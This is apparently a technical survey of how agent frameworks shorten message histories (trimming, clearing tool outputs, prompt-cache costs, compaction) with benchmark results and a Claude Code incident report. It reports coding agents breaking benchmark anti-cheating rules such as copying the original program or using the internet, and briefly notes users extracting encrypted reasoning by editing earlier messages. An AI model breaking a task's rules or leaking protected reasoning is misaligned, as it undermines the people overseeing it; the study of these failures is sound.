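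Extra conversation could lower accuracy even when it added no requirements. When the user asked two clarifying questions about something already settled, average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 88% to 58% on code, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 93% to 92%.

The loss is smaller in question answering. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split multi-fact questions across several turns and let ten models search for documents at each turn. Scores fell by 11.7% on average. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. Much of the loss occurred because searches with the reworded questions found worse documents. Without search, rewording lowered scores by 2.5 points and spreading the question over turns lowered them by 1.5.

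The results above on position and length only cover models up to 2025. In simple lookups, position made a 22-point difference for GPT-3.5-Turbo but no notable difference for later models. Length still affected all 18 models Chroma tested, including some with million-token windows. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are much stronger and may lose far less performance, but the older figures don't measure how much of a million tokens these newer models use well.

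### What to expect in a refinement loop

If the full-history loop from the previous section has a 1,000-token task and adds 2,000 tokens of draft and feedback each round, the task makes up the first 6% of the input in the eighth revision call and the first 2.4% in the twentieth. By then, the early feedback has moved into the middle of the input.

If the main problem were the position of information in the prompt, the model would tend to overlook the task or the feedback from the middle rounds, and repeating them at the end would help. This adds little to the prompt and is probably worth doing, although it may help recent models less.

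Results from Du and colleagues suggest that the length of a history could itself cause a model to write a draft that breaks a requirement, even if the model can quote that requirement correctly. The longest gap they tested was 30,000 tokens, which is how much drafts and feedback separate the task from the next revision after 15 rounds. Moving the requirement to the end would not fully solve the problem, since their models did worse with longer inputs even when the evidence was next to the question.

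Du and colleagues found that shortening the input helped. When Mistral recited the relevant evidence and then solved the problem from the recitation alone, its score on school maths with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. A refinement loop could do the same by having the model extract the task, the latest draft and any unresolved feedback, and sending only those to the next call. The extraction must be accurate, because anything the model leaves out will be missing from the next call. The result also suggests that a framework may benefit from shortening a history well before the window fills up.

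Drafts and feedback also confuse a model more than blank space does. Chroma found that a single sentence resembling the right answer lowered accuracy, that four lowered it further, and that the harm grew with input length. A refinement loop's history contains many such near-matches, because each draft resembles the one before it and old complaints resemble current ones.

The multi-turn effect depends on when the requirements arrive. There is little reason to expect the effect if the task statement is complete before the first draft. But feedback often adds requirements. A grader may work from a rubric that the model hasn't seen, or a test may reveal a case that the instructions never mentioned. The first draft therefore contains guesses, and the model may patch around them in later rounds instead of starting again. Even one late requirement could be enough to cause the effect, since GPT-4o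 and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when Laban and colleagues split an instruction into two parts. Drafts that get longer every round without getting better would be a warning sign. Giving the model the rubric at the start should prevent much of this.

None of these experiments ran a refinement loop, so the size of each effect in such a loop is uncertain. Length may partly explain why full history did worse than notes with lookup in the LabBook comparison, but the full history also contained more failed programs.

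## Removing old messages, tool outputs and reasoning by rule

A framework can shorten a message history with a fixed rule, without calling a model. Trimming removes whole messages. Clearing keeps the messages but deletes the content of old tool outputs or reasoning blocks, or replaces it with a placeholder. Both methods are fast and predictable, but they select content by age, size or type, so they are as likely to remove a user's key requirement as a passing remark from the same point in the conversation.

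### Rules for removing whole messages

In AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework for multi-agent applications, the developer chooses a class from *autogen_core.model_context* that determines which stored messages the model receives. The unbounded class sends all the messages, the buffered class sends the last *n*, and the head-and-tail class sends the first *n* and the last *m*.

Microsoft's *Model Context* gives an example with a buffer that keeps the latest five messages. The program stores the agent's standing instructions outside the buffer and puts them at the front of every call, so they never drop out. The user's messages can. The user asks for things to do in Seattle and then asks what the agent mentioned first. The agent answers correctly because the conversation is only three messages long and still fits in the buffer. By the fourth question, the conversation would be seven messages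 long, and the Seattle question and its answer would have dropped out.

AutoGen's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, has more rules, which Microsoft's *Compaction* describes as experimental. (Microsoft uses "compaction" for any shortening, with or without a model.) A truncation rule removes the oldest non-system messages once the history passes a size limit, and stops at a separate, lower limit. In one example, it starts above 32,000 tokens and continues until 16,000 remain.

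Agent Framework also has a sliding window. The C# version removes whole turns, so it never leaves an answer without its question. But turns vary widely in size. If an agent receives one instruction and then makes 100 rounds of tool calls, that is a single turn, and a rule that keeps the last four turns removes nothing. If the program instead passes each critique to a writer as a user message, every round of revision is a turn, and the same rule removes the original task just before the writer starts its fifth draft.

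LangChain's *Short-term memory*, a guide to the company's open-source agent framework, shows how much the choice of rule matters. In one example, the program keeps the first message and the last three or four. A user introduces himself as Bob, asks for a poem about cats and another about dogs, and then asks what his name is. The agent answers correctly because his introduction was the first message. In another example, the program deletes the two oldest messages after each reply, and the agent tells Bob that he never gave his name, although it had greeted him by name two replies earlier.

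### Keeping tool calls with their outputs

A tool call and its output are separate messages, but a framework has to keep or remove them together. The output carries the call's identifier. If the framework removes only one of them, the model might receive a temperature with no record of which city the agent asked about, or a call with no output.

Removing a tool's output but keeping the call usually causes the request to fail before the model runs, because most providers require the matching output after every tool call, as LangChain warns. Some also expect the history to start with a user message. Agent Framework keeps calls and outputs together by grouping messages before it applies any rule. According to Microsoft, an assistant message that calls tools forms one unit with all the outputs that follow.

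A rule that counts single messages can easily split such a unit. LangChain's trimming example checks whether the number of messages is odd or even, so that the recent messages it keeps start with an assistant message. This works when the messages alternate. But suppose the model asks for two files at once and the framework returns two outputs. After one more tool call and output, the history has six messages, and the rule keeps the first and the last three. Those three start with the output for the second file, but the rule has removed the call that requested it, so most providers would reject the request.

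### Filtering messages or deleting them

A rule can filter what the model receives or delete messages from the stored record. AutoGen's classes filter by providing a view of the stored messages, so a developer can raise the limit from five messages to ten and the older ones reappear. LangChain's deletion command permanently removes messages from the agent's stored state. LangChain presents trimming as a separate technique, but its trimming example also replaces the stored list with the shortened one.

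In a refinement loop, filtering is safer than deletion because it keeps earlier drafts in the record, so the program can return to one if it turns out to be the best. Deletion makes sense when the text shouldn't exist, as with a password that someone pasted into a message. For Claude models, Anthropic tells developers to delete every later reasoning block as well as the message, presumably because the model may have repeated the password there.

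In Agent Framework, when a rule runs and whether it changes the stored history can depend on where the developer attaches it. In the C# version, a rule attached to the chat client runs before every model call and leaves the stored history unchanged. A rule set in the agent's options doesn't run during the tool-calling loop, and any summaries it creates can end up in the stored history. The Python version has separate settings for shortening what the model receives and shortening the stored history. None of these rules affects an agent whose history the model provider manages, such as one that uses OpenAI's stored conversations.

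### A shared buffer that drops the task

Suppose a writer agent and a critic agent share one message history, and the framework sends each agent its own system prompt and the last five messages. The first message in the history is the user's task, followed by draft 1, critique 1, draft 2 and so on.

| Next step | Messages so far | Last five messages | First message and last four |
|---|---:|---|---|
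| Writer writes draft 3 | 5 | Task, draft 1, critique 1, draft 2, critique 2 | The same |
| Critic judges draft 3 | 6 | Draft 1, critique 1, draft 2, critique 2, draft 3 | Task, critique 1, draft 2, critique 2, draft 3 |
| Writer writes draft 4 | 7 | Critique 1, draft 2, critique 2, draft 3, critique 3 | Task, draft 2, critique 2, draft 3, critique 3 |

The first two rounds go well, so a developer who tested only those would find nothing wrong. When the critic judges draft 3, the task has dropped out of its input, so it can only assess whether the draft seems good in general. The writer also lacks the task when it starts draft 4, and its newest feedback is that general assessment. The drafts stay on the subject because each one resembles the last, but a word limit or a required function can disappear without causing an error or either agent flagging it.

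A bigger buffer only delays the loss of the task message. The history holds 2*k* − 1 messages when the writer starts draft *k* and 2*k* when the critic judges it. With a buffer of 20 messages, both agents lose the task at draft 11, or sooner if their tool calls go into the same buffer.

Keeping the first message and the last four fixes the problem for both agents without lengthening the input. AutoGen's head-and-tail class does this with a head of one and a tail of four. One small flaw is that the critic now receives critique 1 without draft 1 and might mistake an old complaint for a current one. A tail of three would suit the critic better because its history ends with a draft. The writer's history ends with a critique, so a tail of four suits it.

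The fix also assumes that the first message contains the whole task. If the user says after the first draft that the text must avoid jargon, the buffer will eventually drop that request like any other message. Copying the task and any later requirements into the system prompt would protect them, but the program would first have to recognise which messages contain requirements.

### Clearing old tool outputs

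Tool outputs are a natural thing to remove first because they are often long and an agent can usually reopen a file if it needs it again. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a beta feature that clears old tool outputs on the company's servers. The developer sets the token count at which clearing starts, the number of recent tool uses to keep, and any tools to exempt. The API then replaces the oldest outputs with placeholder text so the model can detect that something was removed. One example starts clearing at 30,000 tokens, keeps the last three tool uses and never clears web search results.

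Agent Framework can shrink an old tool call and its output to a single line. In C#, the line contains only the tool names, while in Python it also includes a short result, such as "sunny, 18°C".

When a coding agent revises its own work, clearing old tool outputs can remove the feedback on a draft while leaving the draft in the history. The agent often writes its drafts inside tool calls, as the text of an edit, and gets its feedback as tool outputs, such as test logs. Anthropic's clearing feature removes only the outputs by default. Developers can also clear the inputs of old tool calls, which is probably better if they worry that failed drafts will influence the next one.

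### Clearing compared with summaries

Clearing old tool outputs works about as well as having a model summarise the history, at least for fixing software bugs. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *The Complexity Trap* on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other issues from open-source projects. They used SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with a limit of 250 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning, action and tool output. In early tests, tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

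Their clearing method, which they call observation masking, keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the last ten tool outputs. When the agent is about to take turn *t*, the output from turn *i* appears as

- the original text, if *i* ≥ *t* − 10
- a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity", if *i* < *t* − 10

In the summary method, a model condensed 21 turns at a time and kept the 10 newest unchanged, so the first summary came after 31 turns. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

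| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

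The differences in solve rate are small enough to be due to chance in four of the five rows. Masking was cheapest in four rows and cut the cost by about half or more in all but one. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that both methods save money without significantly lowering the solve rate.

Their own statistics contradict this for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. Masking lowered its solve rate by 4 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8), and summaries lowered it by 9. The other model with reasoning showed no loss, but half of its runs ended within about 15 turns, so there was little or nothing to shorten. The only real test of long runs with a reasoning model therefore found that both methods lowered the solve rate. This result may matter more than the other four because the leading agents of late 2026 all reason, but it comes from one model with a small reasoning budget of 800 tokens.

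Summaries also tended to make the agent work longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took an average of 52 turns with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. With Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead, by 13%. The researchers also tried having the summariser criticise the agent's progress and suggest what to do next, much as Reflexion does between attempts. On 150 tasks, this solved no more bugs and made the runs even longer. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost.

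The ten-output limit doesn't suit every agent. Lindenbauer and colleagues chose it because it did best in a trial on 150 of the benchmark's tasks. When they used it with OpenHands, another coding agent, performance dropped sharply, and masking matched summaries only after they raised the limit to 58. They argue that ten turns of OpenHands contain less useful information because OpenHands keeps failed attempts at writing a command in its history, while SWE-agent removes them.

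Masking slows the growth of the history but does not stop it. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and 840 of them are tool output, the history after 100 turns is about 24,400 tokens instead of 100,000, and it still grows by 160 tokens per turn. To limit this growth, Lindenbauer and colleagues masked from the start and summarised only after much longer stretches. With Qwen3-Coder, this was 7% cheaper than masking alone and 11% cheaper than summarising alone. It also solved 2.6 percentage points more tasks than keeping the full history, but that is a difference of only about one task out of 50. Summarising as often as before while also masking raised the cost.

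All of these tests involved software, where tool outputs are unusually long. Masking would save much less in a loop where a writer and a critic exchange prose, because nearly all the text is drafts and feedback. The rule also doesn't depend on whether an output is still current, so it can keep the old contents of a file that the agent has since rewritten while hiding the one error message that still matters.

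### When a shorter prompt costs more

Removing an early message voids the prompt cache for everything after it, which can offset the savings. OpenAI therefore advises developers to add new messages instead of rewriting old ones. Changing the list of tools mid-conversation is also expensive, because tool definitions come before everything else in the prompt.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the prices needed to calculate the effect. With Claude Opus 5.5, a million tokens cost $4 as ordinary input, $5 when the API writes them to the cache for five minutes and $0.20 when it reads them back. Suppose the cache holds 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions followed by 140,000 tokens of messages, and the next call adds 2,000 tokens. If the application keeps the full history, reading the cache costs 3 cents and writing the new tokens costs 1 cent.

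Suppose the framework first removes the older half of the messages. The prompt shrinks from 152,000 tokens to 82,000, but only the 10,000 tokens of instructions still match the cache. The API writes the other 72,000 to the cache, and the input for the call costs about 36 cents, nine times as much as before. Each later call is 1.4 cents cheaper because it reads 70,000 fewer tokens from the cache.

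| Model | Next call with full history | Next call after the cut | Later calls needed to recover the cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 cents | 27.3 cents | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0 cents | 36.2 cents | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0 cents | 72.2 cents | 48 |

In general, if the framework removes *R* tokens and *K* tokens of old messages remain after the cut, the number of calls needed to break even, counting the first, is

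(*K* / *R*) × (*w* − *r*) / *r*

where *w* is the price of writing a token to the cache and *r* is the price of reading it. The newer models need more calls because their cached reads are so cheap compared with writes. A refinement loop of ten rounds would never recover the money.

The worst case is a buffer that removes something on every call, because every call then incurs this penalty. On Opus 5.5, a rolling buffer that keeps 70,000 tokens of old messages would cost about 36 cents of input per call. Sending a full history of a million tokens would cost about 21 cents if the cache held all but the newest 2,000. This compares only price, and the model might well do better work with the shorter prompt.

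Masking has the same problem on a smaller scale, because every call hides one more output from about ten turns back. In the example with 1,000 tokens per turn, the input for the call after turn 100 would cost 5.3 cents with masking and 2.5 cents with the full history. On models with very cheap cached reads, masking may therefore save less today than Lindenbauer and colleagues measured, or nothing. Their prices for Qwen3-32B included no cache discount. But masking also more than halved the cost of running Gemini, where cached tokens were priced as low as a tenth of the usual rate, so real runs may read fewer tokens from the cache than this calculation assumes.

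Developers can reduce the penalty by clearing a lot of the history at once and doing so less often. That is a good reason for Agent Framework's truncation rule to have separate starting and stopping points. For the same reason, Anthropic's clearing feature lets developers set a minimum number of tokens to remove each time.

Switching to a cheaper model can also cost more than it saves. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* gives the example of a 100,000-token conversation with an Opus model. Asking the smaller Haiku model an easy question would be more expensive than asking Opus, because Haiku has no cache of the conversation. At late 2026 prices, this depends on whether the history is longer than 100,000 tokens. Reading it from the cache costs 2 cents with Opus 5.5. Writing it to a new cache for Haiku 5.5 costs 1.25 cents just below that length and 6.25 cents just above it, because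 Haiku's prices rise fivefold there.

All of this assumes that the prompt is still cached. By default, Anthropic keeps a cached prompt for five minutes after its last use. If a user comes back after an hour, the API has to process everything again anyway, so the full history in the example would cost 76 cents and the shortened one 41 cents. A long break is therefore a good time to cut the history, and Anthropic built a feature based on this idea.

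### Clearing reasoning blocks

A reasoning block records why the model did something, which the action may not reveal. Older Claude models kept only the last turn's reasoning by default. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors keep all of it by default, as do all Fable and Mythos models. Developers can override the default to save space, but the cache then can't be used from the first cleared block onward.

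Trimming and clearing older messages can also make an agent lose its later reasoning, because the check described earlier ties each reasoning block to the messages before it. Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could get Claude to reveal the contents of an encrypted reasoning block by editing the messages before it. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

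For these accounts, a buffer or masking rule that runs in the developer's own framework causes an error or makes the API drop the affected reasoning. Dropping it can greatly increase output tokens, probably because the model has to redo the reasoning. Clearing done on Anthropic's servers avoids the problem on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

### The Claude Code fault of March and April 2026

In spring 2026, an error in such a rule made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, noticeably worse for over two weeks. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released a change on March 26 for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The cache would have expired by then, so Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume, and then go back to sending the full reasoning history.

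Instead, once a session had passed the one-hour mark, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request had the API keep only the most recent reasoning block. A user message sent while Claude was using a tool counted as a new turn, so Claude lost even the reasoning for the work in progress, though its edits and tool calls stayed in the history.

Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. They also reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the same error caused the early limits, because the constantly changing history made each request miss the cache. The affected sessions therefore probably became more expensive, although the change behind the error was meant to save money.

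Anthropic did not catch the fault in human or automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, or its own use of the product. The fault appeared only in sessions left idle, which a short test would not include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and changed how messages queued. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

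The episode is good evidence that losing old reasoning can harm an agent, but Anthropic gives no figures for the size of the effect. The company had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4 and didn't restore it until April 7, so for most of the period some users had both problems. On April 16, an instruction to write shorter answers caused a further drop in quality, which lasted until April 20.

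Anthropic later tested whether its automated code reviewer would have caught the error with a newer model. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given the other code repositories it needed for context, but Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models the error had affected, did not.

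## Replacing the history with a summary

In compaction, a model selects what to keep as it summarises the old messages. It can keep a requirement from the user's first message and leave out forty routine file listings. It can also omit or misstate something important, and the next call usually doesn't include the original messages to check against.

### The procedure

Compaction usually works as follows:

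1. The framework or the provider's server finds that the history has reached the compaction threshold.
2. It sends the older messages to a model with a prompt that asks for a summary.
3. It puts the summary in place of those messages and keeps some other material word for word, such as the system prompt and the latest messages.
4. The next call contains the kept material, the summary and any new message. The history then grows until it reaches the threshold again.

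Pi, the coding agent described earlier, keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens unchanged, which Earendil puts at 5 to 20 turns. If compaction starts at 150,000 tokens and the summary takes 3,000, the input changes like this:

| Part of the input | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---:|---:|
| System prompt and tool definitions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Older messages, then their summary | 120,000 | 3,000 |
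| Recent messages | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 150,000 | 33,000 |

Pi writes the summary in a separate request. The system prompt describes the model as a summarisation assistant, and the request specifies sections on the goal, progress and key decisions. A separate request can go to a cheaper model, but it can't reuse the cached conversation. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, reading the 120,000 older tokens as new input costs 48 cents. Adding the summarising instruction to the end of the existing conversation would cost about 3 cents, because the provider could read everything before it from the cache.

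The first call after compaction is also expensive, because the change invalidates the cache for the recent messages. In this example, compaction would pay for itself after about 5 further calls if the summarising request used the cache, and after about 25 if it didn't, not counting the price of the summary's own tokens.

The summarising prompt affects what the summary keeps. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, prompts the model to include the work done, the current task, the files involved, the next steps, lasting user requests and constraints, and important technical decisions with their reasons. The list doesn't include failed approaches. For a refinement loop, a developer would probably want to add rejected drafts, the reasons for rejecting them and any unresolved complaints.

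### When compaction starts

Many frameworks summarize the history only when the context window is 90% to 95% full. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, starts at 90% by default. Claude's automatic summarization starts at 150,000 tokens by default, and Amazon's guide to it lists a minimum setting of 50,000. One of OpenAI's developer kits counts items instead of tokens, with a default limit of 10.

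Starting too late can make compaction impossible, because the old messages have to fit in the summarising model's own window. As with trimming, the framework can shorten the history to well below the threshold that triggers compaction. deepset's *Context Compaction*, a guide to the company's Haystack framework, gives an example in which compaction starts when the history fills 70% of the window and aims to reduce it to 40%.

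*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) criticises fixed triggers. If the framework waits for the window to fill, outdated and mistaken text influences the model for many steps before it is removed. If the framework compacts at regular intervals, it may interrupt a subtask and remove details the model still needs. The paper's system lets the model decide when to compact. Pi more simply checks the length only after a turn ends, unless a request has already failed for being too long.

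A short refinement loop may never reach the threshold. With 10,000 tokens of instructions and 5,000 tokens of draft and feedback per round, the history takes 28 rounds to reach 150,000 tokens. A coding agent that makes dozens of tool calls per revision could reach that size within a round or two. Compaction does the most harm between the feedback and the revision, because the writer would then work from a paraphrase of the feedback. Keeping the latest messages word for word prevents this.

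### Four current designs

| Design | What starts compaction | What it keeps word for word | Form of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | The framework near the limit, or the user | System prompt, tools and about 20,000 recent tokens | Plain text |
| Anthropic, on demand | The developer's program | Recent turns, if the developer chooses | A block that goes first in the message list |
| OpenAI | The server at a set length, or the developer's program | Sometimes earlier items, such as a user message | An encrypted item |
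| Inspect's summary method | The framework at 90% of the window | System messages and the original input | A text message |

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends the on-demand service over the older automatic one, though both are in beta. The automatic service drops everything before the summary, so developers who want to keep recent turns have to pause the process and add them back. The on-demand service can keep those turns and, under certain conditions, their reasoning blocks. A developer's own summariser would fail the check that ties reasoning to earlier messages.

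Developers can write their own summarising prompt for Claude, but it completely replaces the default, which instructs Claude to include the state of the work, next steps and lessons. A developer who writes only "keep all of the user's rules" therefore removes those instructions.

OpenAI describes its compaction item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. The item carries forward earlier reasoning as well as the state of the work, which a plain-text summary may not do, but neither a person nor a separate critic can check it for a missing requirement. Pi's text summary is easy to inspect, and a model from another company can continue from it.

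The most important difference for refinement is whether the original task stays in the input. Inspect always keeps it, but other designs keep it only if the summary includes it.

### Five methods on long tasks

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested compaction on tasks that take agents hours. They used OpenCode throughout, so that differences in tools or instructions between frameworks couldn't affect the results. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

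- PaperBench asks an agent to write the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. The researchers used three of its 20 papers.
- ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. They used two file managers, broot and nnn.
- PostTrainBench asks an agent to improve a small language model with further training. They used two models and three target tests.

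Salle and colleagues first varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold on PaperBench and ProgramBench. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at 160,000 tokens and two at 380,000. PostTrainBench scores varied too much to show whether the threshold mattered.

GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on PaperBench when compaction came early. It scored about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above but only 0.38 at 160,000, where it averaged nearly 28 compactions per run. Its ProgramBench score hardly changed. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely filled enough of its window to need compaction, so its results provide little evidence about compaction's effects.

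They then compared five methods at the 160,000-token threshold. In the baseline, the agent summarised its own work, and the other four methods each changed one thing about the baseline. The table shows their PaperBench scores.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The agent's own summary | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Also clear old tool outputs | Little change | Little change | Little change |
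| Also save the full history to a file | Little change | Little change | about 0.24 |
| Discard older reasoning before summarising | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Have Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | Little change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

None of the methods clearly beat the baseline on any benchmark. Saving the full history should make compaction lossless, but it didn't help, perhaps because the agent has to know what is missing before it looks for it. Discarding reasoning hurt performance only for GPT-5.4. Using a smaller model to write the summary lowered both OpenAI models' scores by 16 to 20 points but had no clear effect on Opus. Salle and colleagues suggest that this may be because Opus and Haiku come from the same company. A developer who tests a compaction method with one model therefore can't assume that it will suit another.

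Salle and colleagues ran each task only twice per setting, so each PaperBench score is based on about six runs. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission. For the two models with million-token windows, the compaction thresholds ranged only from 16% to 38% of the window, so the results don't show what happens when compaction starts only at 900,000 tokens.

### Rules that disappear from the summary

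The ProgramBench instructions contain three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. These rules are in the first user message, which OpenCode replaces with a summary along with the rest of the history, so they remain in the context only if the summary repeats them.

Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for the three rules. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of them, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three in 80% of its summaries, and Opus never did. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand and mostly agreed with Sonnet's judgments, which were usually too lenient where the two differed.

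Summaries from later in a run omitted more rules. The average number missing was 0.92 after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Each summary is partly a summary of the one before it, so once a rule is dropped, later summaries can't recover it. But these averages combine the models, and Opus compacted much less often than the GPT models, so part of the rise probably comes from the GPT models producing a larger share of the later summaries.

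*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Markelon et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that long threads and multiple compactions can make the model less accurate. Haystack reduces this problem by leaving older summaries unchanged until it needs to combine them to free up space.

It isn't clear that losing a rule makes an agent break it. Among runs that had followed the rules up to the first compaction, agents broke a missing rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a surviving rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%), counting each rule after each compaction as one case. That difference could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 12 Opus runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction.

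The researchers also examined SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between people and coding agents. From 44 sessions with at least one compaction, they extracted 269 instructions that still applied at compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. With a second model as judge, the overall measured loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, and instructions about what to build again survived best.

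Salle and colleagues explain both sets of results by where the information is stored. On these benchmarks, the code remains on disk, so after compaction the agent can reopen its files and work out most of what it was doing. But a rule such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation. Agents can therefore score well on a benchmark even when their summaries omit instructions that a user would care about.

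### Work saved in files and work held only in messages

A later benchmark, *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested this explanation more directly on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. It stopped a successful run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions and had one of 12 models compress the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and the original instructions, with only as many actions left as the successful run had needed.

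The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. With the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, it finished 68.5%. The next table shows the average success rates for web searches and for coding. The last two columns show the rates when the agent had no summary.

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, with saved files only | Coding, starting over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
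| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

In coding, late compaction did little harm because most of the work was already in the files. At the 25% point, the agent did about as well with the files alone as with the files and a summary. Later, the summary added about 14 points, presumably by recording decisions and next steps that the code didn't show. In search, the evidence existed only in the messages, so there was more to lose as the run went on.

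Chen and colleagues also examined the failures and found that when a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done. Some summaries turned a tentative idea into a settled conclusion. This was more common in runs that stopped early (56.7%) than in runs that used all their allowed actions (46.0%).

The test was harsher than ordinary compaction. At the 25% point, the coding histories averaged only 2,300 tokens, so a summary had room for roughly 230. Even with the full history, a rerun might sometimes need more actions than the successful run, so not every failure is due to the summary.

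These results suggest that a refinement loop should save its drafts outside the message history. If a draft exists only in a message, compaction replaces the text with a description of it, and the model has to write the lost passages again. A program that saves drafts as files, or always sends the latest one in full, avoids this. The feedback still needs to be preserved because it usually exists only in the messages.

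### Summarising or starting again

For a hard search, discarding the history can work better than summarising it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, compares the two on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The model's context window held 128,000 tokens, and at least a fifth of the questions needed more.

Without any shortening, the model scored 51.4. DeepSeek tried several methods that took effect when the history passed 80% of the window. Summarising the history and continuing raised the score to 60.2, with an average of 364 steps per question. Discarding all previous tool calls and their outputs was more efficient and raised the score to 67.6. Discarding worked about as well as running several independent searches and choosing the one with the fewest steps, but took far fewer steps in total.

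A likely reason is that a summary also passes on any mistaken theory about the answer, while an agent with no record of its earlier searches may try something else. Discarding the record works when the agent has plenty of steps left and loses little by starting again. In *CompAct-Bench*, where the number of remaining actions was fixed, search agents did much better with a summary than without one. The comparison also involved one model with a fairly small window. In coding, the study of observation masking described earlier found little difference between clearing old outputs and summarising.

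Summaries work poorly when every detail matters. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which a GPT-5 agent that compacted its history scored 70.5 on a version of BrowseComp but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

### Training models to write and use summaries

Developers have begun to train models for compaction instead of relying on a prompt. According to Salle and colleagues, the code editor company Cursor trains its Composer model with reinforcement learning on tasks that include summarising its own work. ReSum trains a separate model to write the summaries, then trains the agent to continue from them. MemAgent trains a model to keep a memory of fixed length while it reads a long text.

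In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Suppose an agent summarises its work halfway through fixing a bug. If the summary leaves out the name of the failing test, the second half of the run is more likely to fail. Over many runs, training should favour summaries that include such details, without the need to list them in a prompt.

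The reward also determines what the model learns to leave out. If it depends only on whether the program works, the model isn't penalized for dropping an instruction like "ask me before changing the database" from its summary. Such training could therefore improve benchmark scores without teaching the model to keep a user's instructions, unless the reward also covers them.

Salle and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why GPT-5.4 tolerated frequent compaction better than GPT-5.3-Codex. Models with million-token windows may have had more training in continuing from a summary, or newer models may write better summaries. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

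### Hiding the delay

Compaction delays the next reply because a model has to read much of the history and write the summary, and the provider then has to process the shortened input. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026), which proposes an alternative, puts the delay at several seconds. It also points out that compaction can introduce errors just when the agent has the least room left to find and correct them.

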